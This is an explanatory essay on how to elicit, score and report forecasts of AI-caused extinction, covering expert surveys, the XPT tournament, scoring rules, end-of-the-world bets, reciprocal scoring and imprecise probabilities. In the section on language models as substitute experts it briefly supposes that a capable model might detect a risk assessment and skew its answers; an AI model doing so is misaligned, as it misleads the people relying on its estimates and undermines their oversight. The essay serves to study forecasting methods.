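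Another problem with surveys of experts is that most experts don't reply. Grace and colleagues reached 18,459 working email addresses and got answers from 15% of them. They described the subject only vaguely in the invitation so that it wouldn't especially attract worried researchers, and their offer of $50 brought in people who might otherwise have ignored it. They looked for signs that respondents differed from non-respondents and found none that would change the results much. But nobody knows what the other 85% think about extinction. If their mean were 5%, the mean for everyone contacted would be (0.15 × 16.2%) + (0.85 × 5%) = 6.7%.

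In the XPT, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people prioritize AI risk. Contact with the movement could have raised the experts' estimates, but the attendance figures alone don't prove that it did. People who study existential risk have professional reasons to attend such meetups, and they may have gone because the evidence had already convinced them of the risk. Comparing the estimates of experts who had and had not attended would be more informative.

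The tournament also lost 51% of its experts before it ended, compared with 19% of its superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI might kill everyone. A personality test at the start would have made it possible to check this.

Survey estimates of AI risk depend heavily on who counts as an expert. In a recent survey of AI safety leaders, the median estimate was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. These leaders know the arguments better than almost anyone, but few people who put the risk at 0.1% would make a career of reducing it. Their median is therefore poor evidence of what a wider group of experts would say after studying the question equally hard, though it is good evidence of what the field's leaders believe.

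The choice of forecasters also affects the estimate. A commenter on the XPT announcement pointed out that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the prediction platform Metaculus had done very well in a public forecasting contest, and that both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster in the XPT. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that the pattern could arise because the forecasters belonged to the same community. Still, it weakens the claim that good forecasters are skeptical and only specialists are worried.

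Respondents' answers may also depend on who is asking. *Existential risk from AI survey results* raises the possibility that people gave higher estimates because they knew the surveyor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its alarm about AI. Making people answer under their own names might lower the estimates, if those with high ones are reluctant to publish them.

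### A procedure for one respondent

An interviewer can't remove all these influences but can make them visible. Suppose an economist called Nadia agrees to estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

She should first read a written definition. Karger's team spent about six months on definitions for the XPT, and the one for an AI-caused catastrophe ran to about three pages. She then privately writes down her estimate, 1%, and her reasons before she hears anyone else's number. The XPT also collected private first answers, so its organisers know that the experts' median for extinction caused by AI later fell from 6% to 3%.

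An expert should give a number even if she would prefer a phrase such as "very unlikely". Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) found that people misread verbal probabilities and that finer numerical scales make forecasts more accurate. If the answer options jumped from 0% to 1%, most of the skeptics' estimates would fall between them.

The interviewer then repeats her answer in another format: 1%, or 1,000 out of 100,000 possible futures. It helps to keep the denominator fixed. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against comparing risks in the form "1 in X", because some readers think "1 in 700" is a bigger risk than "1 in 500" when they see the larger number. It also recommends giving a probability in several formats together.

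The next step is to compare the risk with known ones, which should cover the whole range of probabilities so that they don't all bias the estimate in the same direction. Nadia's list includes rolling a five on a die (1 in 6), ever dying in a car accident (about 1 in 100), dying by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president (1 in 10 million). She decides that extinction from AI is less likely than dying in a car accident but much more likely than dying by lightning. The interviewer asks her to choose a range before a number. She picks 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, then settles on 1 in 400, or 0.25%.

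The last step is to check whether Nadia's answers are coherent. When asked about separate routes to extinction, she gives 0.2% to AI killing everyone deliberately, 0.1% to AI doing so by accident and 0.1% to people misusing AI. If the routes don't overlap, these probabilities add up to 0.4%, which is more than her total. She decides that she had forgotten about misuse and raises the total to 0.4%. Such mistakes are common even among technical people. In the 2023 survey of researchers, 196 respondents gave a milestone a lower probability of having been reached by a later year than by an earlier one.

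The interviewer should keep all three totals, 1%, 0.25% and 0.4%, with the reason for each change. Publishing only the last would hide that the method cut the respondent's estimate to a quarter and then raised it partway back. In a larger survey, the organisers can split respondents randomly into two halves and give each half a different list of examples. If the two medians differ widely, or many people choose the lowest example on their list, the answers reflect the form more than the respondents' beliefs, and the organisers should report both medians.

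Written reasons help readers interpret a probability. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is the published account of the XPT, a tournament in which both groups had to explain their probabilities. With these explanations, a reader can see whether someone who answered 0.4% has thought about misuse or has only picked a small number.

### Formal protocols

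Engineers, ecologists and health economists have used structured versions of this procedure for years. Two well-known ones are IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") and SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework). Both add a trained facilitator, a fixed order of steps and a written record. Experts give a range as well as a best guess.

In IDEA, each expert studies the question and answers alone. The group then sees everyone's answers without names and discusses why they differ. Each expert then gives a second private answer, and the facilitator combines these second answers by a fixed rule, usually an average. SHELF also begins with individual judgements, but ends with the group agreeing on a distribution that an impartial observer might reasonably hold after listening to the discussion.

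For the dispute about AI risk, IDEA has the advantage of keeping each person's final answer. SHELF's agreed distribution is useful to an engineer who needs one input for a safety calculation. But with a group whose estimates range from 0.12% to 20%, SHELF would either fail to reach agreement or produce a compromise that nobody believes and that leaves the disagreement out of the record. Neither protocol solves the problem of whom to invite.

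### Language models as substitute experts

Good experts are scarce and these procedures take a lot of their time, so some researchers have started to ask language models instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists compared three sources of estimates: experts in a field such as cybersecurity, skilled general forecasters, and language models playing the part of experts.

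The participants rated human specialists as the most valid source, but said few understand both their own field and AI. They thought superforecasters could compete with specialists on some questions. It remained unclear whether this extends to technical questions, such as how much a given model would help with one step of a cyberattack.

Workshop participants disagreed about using language models to estimate risk. Some objected that the method was new and had little evidence behind it, while others were eager to see it tested. Jackson and colleagues cite promising studies in which models' risk estimates correlated closely with those of human experts or with known answers. But a model's estimates would correlate perfectly with the experts' even if they were always ten times as high, so a high correlation doesn't rule out large errors. Other studies found that answers differ from one model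 to the next and that models do better on subjects well covered in their training data.

Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also circular. The models learned from the same public argument their estimates are meant to inform, and a more capable model might detect that it is taking part in a risk assessment and skew its answers. Policymakers may distrust even accurate results. Jackson and colleagues still do not rule the method out, because so few human experts are available. They recommend putting models through the same kind of structured process as people, overseen by human experts, and testing the models' estimates against real data where they exist.

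## Rewarding and checking forecasts of an event that cannot be scored

Careful questioning can reveal what people believe, but it gives them little reason to research the subject or to report a view their colleagues would dislike. Forecasting tournaments instead reward accuracy. Once the outcome is known, the organisers use a formula called a scoring rule to score each person's probability against it.

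### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give two rules for yes-or-no questions. In both, f is the probability that the forecaster gave to the answer that turned out to be correct:

Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²

Logarithmic score = ln(f)

The Brier score runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The logarithmic score runs from 0 (best) down to minus infinity. If someone gives an event a 20% chance, f, the probability they gave to the actual outcome, is 0.2 if the event happens and 0.8 if it doesn't.

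Both rules are "proper", meaning people expect their best score when they report what they believe. Suppose Maya thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. The table shows her expected score for each of four possible reports.

| Maya's report | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
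| 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −∞ |
| 10% | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.34 | −0.54 |
| 20% | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 | −0.50 |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.40 | −0.59 |

The honest report has the best expected score under either rule. With the Brier score, if Maya believes the probability is p and reports r, her expected score is 2p(1 − p) + 2(r − p)². Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when r equals p.

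Scoring rules that look just as sensible can reward lying. If the organisers penalised Maya by the distance between her report and the outcome, her average penalty would be 0.32 for honestly reporting 20% but only 0.20 for falsely reporting 0%.

Karger and colleagues want to keep scoring rules symmetric for existential risks, so that forecasters report what they believe, and let policymakers weigh the stakes afterward. Some people prefer an asymmetric rule because underestimating these risks is much worse than overestimating them. But if the Brier penalty were ten times as large when the event happened, someone who believed the probability was 1% would minimize their expected penalty by reporting 9.2%.

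### Why the rules fail for extinction

Nobody can collect a prize after humanity has died out, so a forecaster who cares only about the money can ignore the outcomes in which everyone dies. Only the third column of Maya's table then matters to her, and the report that pays best in that column is 0%, whether she believes the risk is 1% or 90%.

*The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, describes how the XPT's organisers tried to avoid this problem. They offered most of the money for other things, such as persuasive arguments and correct forecasts of smaller disasters that might precede extinction. For extinction itself, they mostly relied on people with good track records to give their honest impressions.

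Survivors of a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity could still pay and collect prizes for forecasts, but for a question about 2100 they would have to wait 74 years. A $1,000 prize paid then is worth about $27 now to someone who could earn 5% a year on their money.

The scores also barely distinguish between small probabilities.

| Forecast | Brier score if no catastrophe | Logarithmic score if no catastrophe | Brier score if catastrophe | Logarithmic score if catastrophe |
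|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000002 | −0.001 | 1.996 | −6.9 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | −0.010 | 1.960 | −4.6 |
| 20% | 0.08 | −0.22 | 1.28 | −1.6 |

If no catastrophe occurs, the Brier scores for forecasts of 0.1% and 1% differ by about 0.0002 on a scale that runs to 2. They differ by less than 0.04 even if the catastrophe occurs. Karger and colleagues prefer the logarithmic score for such risks because, after a catastrophe, it penalizes a forecast of 0.1% much more heavily than one of 1%, and the penalty for a forecast of 0% is infinite. But it also barely separates the 0.1% and 1% forecasts if the century passes without a catastrophe. Survival is only 1.009 times as probable at a risk of 0.1% as at a risk of 1%, so it is very weak evidence for the lower figure.

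Over many similar events, small differences in forecasters' scores would add up, but slowly. Suppose two people forecast 100 unrelated disasters, each with a 1% chance of happening. One correctly says 1% every time and the other says 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none happens, in which case the second person gets the better score despite being wrong by a factor of ten. Extinction forecasts can't be compared over many events like this, because there is only one history to observe.

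### Bets that pay in advance

A bet on the end of the world can work if the optimist pays first. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who fears that AI will soon destroy the world. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't destroyed the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announces a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and must repay $500, also adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date.

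Ignoring interest, Colbourn has gained $250 and expects to repay $500 multiplied by the chance of survival. These amounts are equal when that chance is 50%, so the bet favours him only if he puts the chance of doom above 50%.

Interest strongly affects how likely doom must be for these bets to pay. If money can earn 5% a year above inflation, Yudkowsky's $100 grows to $189 in 13 years, and his bet pays if he thinks doom has more than a 6% chance. Colbourn's $250 grows to only $304 in four years, so he must think the chance is above 39%. Both bets double Caplan's money if he wins, but someone who put the chance of doom by 2030 at 20% should have taken Yudkowsky's side of the first and Caplan's side of the second.

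Caplan adds that he has never met a doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks they should if they took their view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 95%, but someone who puts it at 20% has, by their own estimate, an 80% chance of living to repay the debt. Even very worried people would also need to find a willing lender.

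Colbourn has also accepted €10,000 in a bet with Vasco Grilo that runs to the end of 2027, which Grilo describes in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all by the end of 2027*. Colbourn had said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo guessed that the risk of extinction was 1 in 10 million a year.

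One commenter on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* argued that a worried person would do better to donate money to a campaign for a pause now than to lock up twice that amount as security for the repayment. Commenters also discussed whether an ordinary loan, which too would go unpaid after extinction, might be cheaper than a bet. The reply was that the only loans available were backed by cryptocurrency and cost about 10% a year. A person's willingness to bet therefore depends on their access to credit as well as their fear of AI.

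The larger weakness is that a bet shows only whether each person's probability is above or below a threshold. An optimist with an estimate of 10% could have accepted the same terms as Grilo, whose estimate was far lower. To separate someone at 0.1% from someone at 1%, the threshold would have to be about 0.5%, which means repaying €10,050 for every €10,000. One year's interest on €10,000 at 5% is €500, ten times the €50 meant to measure the difference in their beliefs.

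People can instead bet on something that would happen before a catastrophe and leave everyone alive. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, by Caplan, describes a bet on a dramatic change in the world economy. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if one of several conditions, such as a fourfold increase in inflation-adjusted world output, plausibly holds in at least one year by the end of 2044. Caplan, who would have to pay, decides what counts as plausible. The bet tests whether AI will transform the economy, but Karnofsky is undecided whether that would be good or bad. In the 2023 debate project, the concerned and the skeptics gave nearly the same probability that AI would surpass humans in most economic work by 2100, so even a clear result might do little to show who is right about catastrophe.

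### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the unknown outcome with something the organisers can observe within days. They divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams, ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast, and award larger prizes for closer predictions.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) why this might produce honest forecasts. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could agree on 0 without doing any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three settle on any of these numbers, none of them gains by changing it alone.

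If Bob and Charlie know that one player always does the serious work, and they expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer, their best strategy is to do the work themselves and report what they find.

The researchers tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on questions about outcomes at the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third entered a lottery unrelated to their forecasts. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery. When the researchers scored each person's whole range of forecasts, the accuracy group did slightly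 better than the reciprocal scoring group (−0.61 against −0.51).

For short-term questions, predicting a good panel's forecasts motivates people about as well as predicting the actual outcome. This doesn't show that the panel would be right about the year 2100.

A second study shows that two groups can agree and both be wrong. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams could read the same epidemiological models and news, so their agreement came partly from shared sources. Karger and colleagues warn that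 agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

The method can also reward people for hiding their views. Karger, Monrad and colleagues identify four ways in which this or something like it could happen, and suggest remedies:

| What goes wrong | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| A forecaster thinks the other team is biased and copies the bias | Recruit people with strong records |
| She ignores evidence that the other team probably hasn't seen | Use large teams whose members share information |
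| She makes a lazy guess and expects others to do the same | Require written reasons and visible contributions to discussion |
| She agrees on answers with a friend on the other team | Keep team membership secret or use more than two teams |

For the second problem, they imagine an obscure article that each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding. The chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This calculation assumes that the opponents search independently and can access the evidence, so it would not apply to a confidential test result known only inside one AI company.

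After the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey (37%) admitted that they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs. They put the average difference at about 15%, which is small compared with the gaps between forecasts in the AI dispute.

The temptation would be much greater there. Suppose an expert thinks AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and she must predict the forecast of a team of superforecasters like those in the XPT, whose median was 0.38%. She would earn most by reporting 0.38%, however good her reasons for 3%. The argument about Anna, Bob and Charlie works only if careful people expect each other to reach the same answer. But Karger and colleagues reported that XPT participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side changed the other's forecasts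 much.

The XPT also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of existential risk and to be more accurate on short-range questions. They may have had better judgement in general, or they may have found it easier to predict people who thought as they did, since 80 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, most of whom gave low estimates. It is unclear whether skill at predicting others also goes with accuracy on long-range questions.

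### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

Forecasts of other people's answers are also easy to misreport. LEAP's 23% "chance" of rapid progress was the share of panelists that the average expert expected to choose the rapid scenario. The institute asked about votes because it wanted a forecast it could later score, and nobody can objectively measure whether progress has been "rapid".

In November 2025, a reader objected that choosing a scenario meant only that it was the best match among three, not that everything in it had happened. The institute agreed to correct this. In an update to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the same reader then raised the more serious problem that the answers were not probabilities.

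Two invented panelists show how little the answer reveals about their beliefs:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| Petra | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |

Omar calculates (0.10 × 95%) + (0.90 × 15%) = 23%. He considers rapid progress less than half as likely as Petra does, but he expects some panelists to choose "rapid" even if it hasn't happened.

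The institute reworded its report to describe an expected share of votes, but defended the format because it allows scoring in 2030 and because a group's verdict is less sensitive to one stubborn person's opinion. Both are good reasons to include the question, but they don't make its answer a probability. Rewording the report also couldn't correct the answers of panelists who had misread the question, as at least one superforecaster said he had. A survey can avoid the problem by asking panelists first for their own probability and then for their prediction of the vote. The error affected one of 18 questions, but that question came closest to asking how fast AI would advance overall.

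### Judging people by their record

Another approach is to give more weight to people who have forecast other events well. This rewards accuracy on questions with known answers, so a lone dissenter can gain influence by being right. It works only if that skill carries over to forecasting an AI catastrophe.

It also needs many questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that reliably separating skill from luck takes around 100, and notes that the tournament that first identified superforecasters took nine months to build a sufficient record.

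That record comes from questions about events that looked between 10% and 90% likely and would resolve soon, because the organisers chose them that way, as Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert*. They write that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of superforecasters' methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They were replying to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who had dismissed the programme as useless for extreme risks. Tetlock and colleagues argued that no one had tested how far the skill extends, and that anyone who decides which extreme risks deserve money is already making a rough judgement of probability.

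The XPT allowed a direct test on questions closer to the subject. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, on topics including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more.

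| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

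The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better if the results were independent. But unexpectedly fast progress in language models could have produced all four, in which case together they are little more evidence than a single result would be.

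The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on climate technology. They had forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters had forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. The experts had expected faster technological change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

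Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen, which suited these rules. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

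The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their long-run estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In this group, giving more weight to the most accurate short-run forecasters would have favoured neither the concerned nor the skeptics.

These results therefore give no grounds for dismissing the experts as poor forecasters, or for siding with the superforecasters because of their earlier record. They do justify less confidence in the superforecasters' predictions of how fast AI will improve, but none of the 38 could settle whether faster improvement makes a catastrophe more likely.

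The lack of correlation doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-run risks either. There were 38 questions, well short of 100, and only some were about AI. The participants were also similar in accuracy, so luck could account for much of their ranking and hide a real relationship.

More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by a ratio of 9. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.09 (99% / 91%).

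## Recording ignorance as well as probability

If no score can show whose estimate of catastrophe is right, governments may have no good reason to use any of them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind academics forecasting extinction. They object to the use of such forecasts in public policy, for these reasons:

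1. A government should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it must be able to justify any probability it acts on.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability with data on similar past events, a reliable theory of how the event would come about, or a proven record of good judgement.
3. No past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI.
4. No theory of technological progress and governance is reliable enough.
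5. Nobody's record shows skill at forecasting such an event.

People have long based probabilities on past events. In 1662, the merchant John Graunt worked out from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before the age of six. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that anyone could check his sums. Forecasters of AI risk have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

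A theory can sometimes make up for missing data. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that destroyed a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. They can make these estimates because an asteroid strike is a purely physical process.

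That leaves personal judgement as the basis for estimates. The middle half of AI experts' extinction estimates in the XPT ran from 0.25% to 12%, and participants mostly supported their numbers with speculation. A track record reveals little about how well someone forecasts rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who know every event's true probability, except that one of them never answers below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score, we would need about 100 million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

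Those totals assume that the two people forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, their shared luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. About 1,000 would be enough if every event had a true probability below 1%. But only 38 XPT questions had known answers by mid-2025, and people who forecast such questions well might not forecast extinction well.

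In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can be sure whether some policies would raise or lower the risk. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave society exposed if one of those companies failed. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that restrictions aimed at harms nobody has yet seen need a stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive measure could address the same risk.

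Narayanan, who co-wrote the LEAP paper, still sees a use for forecasts of measurable milestones. He also told Persuasion in 2026 that it is valid to worry about existential threats. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* (2026) goes further than he does in its criticism, calling the risk "completely unquantifiable".

### What a refusal implies

The usual reply, which Tetlock and colleagues also made to Taleb, is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a rule on AI development would cost $1 trillion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the catastrophe would otherwise have more than a 1% chance of happening. A government that rejects the rule because nobody can give a reliable probability is acting as if the chance were below 1%, and that assumption is harder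 to challenge because the government hasn't stated it.

A real decision rarely reveals such an exact number. If the rule had only a one-in-ten chance of working, the threshold would be 10%, so a government could reject it while believing the risk was 5%. It might also reject the rule on principle, because the rule restricts freedom. The reply shows that governments must make some judgement about the risk, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate more reliable.

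A reader of the 2024 essay objected to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development was likely to increase existential risk. If the risk is too uncertain to estimate, the reader argued, they can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. Governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk turned out to be high.

Part of the dispute is about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why forecasters might overestimate the risk, but not why they might underestimate it, because people use high estimates to argue for limits on freedom. But a company that builds a dangerous system exposes people to a risk they haven't agreed to, so a government that allows this needs a justification too.

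*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would lack the data to choose between its hypotheses, so better reasoning alone won't settle the probability of such a catastrophe. Someone who gives a probability of 20% should therefore also record how much evidence it rests on.

### Several models of the world

One way is to list accounts of how AI might develop, give each a credence, and estimate the risk if that account is true. As with the scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress, the overall probability is the average of those risks, weighted by the credences.

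Suppose Farah thinks there is a 5% chance that advanced AI will resist control by default, and puts the risk at 80% if it does. She thinks there is a 95% chance that developers will be able to correct their systems, and puts the risk at 0.1% if they can. Her total is (0.05 × 80%) + (0.95 × 0.1%) = 4.1%. Gus also says 4.1%, but he gives that figure under every model he can think of.

If the government had to decide on the $1 trillion rule today, Farah and Gus would both support it, because 4.1% is above the 1% threshold. If a $0.5 trillion research programme could first reveal which of Farah's models is right, she would want the rule only if the programme showed that AI resists control by default. Her expected cost would be 0.5 + (0.05 × 1) + (0.95 × 0.1) = $0.645 trillion, which is less than the $1 trillion cost of adopting the rule at once. Gus would consider the programme a waste of money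 because no result would change his estimate.

The average can mislead when the possible risks span many orders of magnitude. Someone with no idea how likely catastrophe is might give equal weight to every order of magnitude from 1 in 10 billion up to certainty. Their median would be 1 in 100,000, but their average would be 4.3%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the risk is above 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the average of such a range, although the median may be closer to what people mean by a "true belief". The average is the right number for a decision if the person means the weights seriously, but they have no reason to trust the 4.3% if they chose the weights only to say "I don't know".

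Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, preferred to show the whole distribution and warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6%, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3%. A commenter on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, thought Bates was far too confident in choosing a geometric average.

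### A range without weights

People who feel unable to weight the models can instead state a set of probabilities, each of which they consider compatible with the evidence. Philosophers call such a set an imprecise credence. Its lowest and highest members are the lower and upper probabilities. An interval such as 0.1% to 20% includes every probability between those ends and gives no more weight to the middle than to the ends.

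An interval doesn't determine a decision without a decision criterion. With a range of 0.1% to 20%, the expected loss without the $1 trillion rule ranges from $0.1 trillion to $20 trillion. Someone who compares worst cases would adopt the rule, but someone who permits any choice that is best under at least one probability in the interval could adopt or reject it.

Bayesians, who hold that a rational person's credence should be a single probability, reply that the interval only postpones the choice of a number. They also point out that decisions based on worst cases can throw money away. Suppose Hana puts the chance of a US licensing law for AI by 2030 at 10% to 80%, and someone offers her two bets:

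- Bet A pays $15 if there is no law and costs her $10 if there is.
- Bet B pays $15 if there is a law and costs her $10 if there isn't.

Bet A has an expected loss of $5 at a probability of 80%, and bet B has an expected loss of $7.50 at 10%. Hana would refuse both if she judged each alone by its worst case, even though taking both guarantees her a $5 gain. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one of them, since A is favourable below 60% and B above 40%. Defenders of imprecise credences answer that Hana can accept the pair as a package if she knows that both are on offer.

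Evidence may also fail to narrow the range. If a warning sign has the same likelihood ratio for every member of the set, the ratio between the highest and lowest odds stays the same, and a range from 0% to 100% does not change.

Bayesians also ask why the ends of a range, such as 0.1% and 20%, are any easier to justify than a single number between them. Defenders of ranges reply that someone with little evidence has no grounds for choosing 3% over 4%, so a single number would exaggerate what they know.

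### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes notation from evidence theory, which measures the evidence for a claim separately from the evidence against it. For example, if you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that between one and four of the six faces have a star. If you assume that stars are as common on the hidden faces as on the visible ones, the probability of rolling a star is one in three.

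Lohn records this position as a triplet, [C, N, I], whose parts add up to 1. C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The triplet for the star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Two definitions follow:

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Belief measures the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is 100% minus the evidence against it. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder, the Belief that he is guilty is 80%. The Belief that he is innocent is zero, because the 20% chance that the witness is unreliable is not evidence of innocence.

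Lohn turns a triplet into a probability by dividing C by C + N, which leaves out the ignorance. Another simple method is to split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. The table compares the results.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability, C / (C + N) | Probability, ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
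| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

Lohn's formula gives 25% for both the second and third rows. The second-row expert has complete evidence and considers catastrophe a one-in-four risk. The third-row expert has almost no evidence, although the little there is points against catastrophe by three to one. If we treat Belief and Plausibility as a lower and upper probability, the expected loss without the $1 trillion rule is $25 trillion for the second-row expert. For the third-row expert, it is between $0.1 trillion and $99.7 trillion, which is a stronger reason to pay for research than to choose a policy. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility do not always work as bounds on a probability, particularly after someone combines conflicting evidence.

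The formula turns the last triplet, in which the expert is 25% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, into a probability of 100%. It gives no answer for complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1]. Converting a triplet back to one number therefore brings back the arbitrary choice that the triplet was meant to avoid.

Triplets can also change what a disagreement appears to be about. At the start of the 2023 debate project, the median probability of catastrophe was 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among the skeptics. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. They would then have disagreed only about the evidence against catastrophe. Their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for it, since concerned participants cited extinctions caused by more intelligent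 species, while skeptics cited the slowness of major change.

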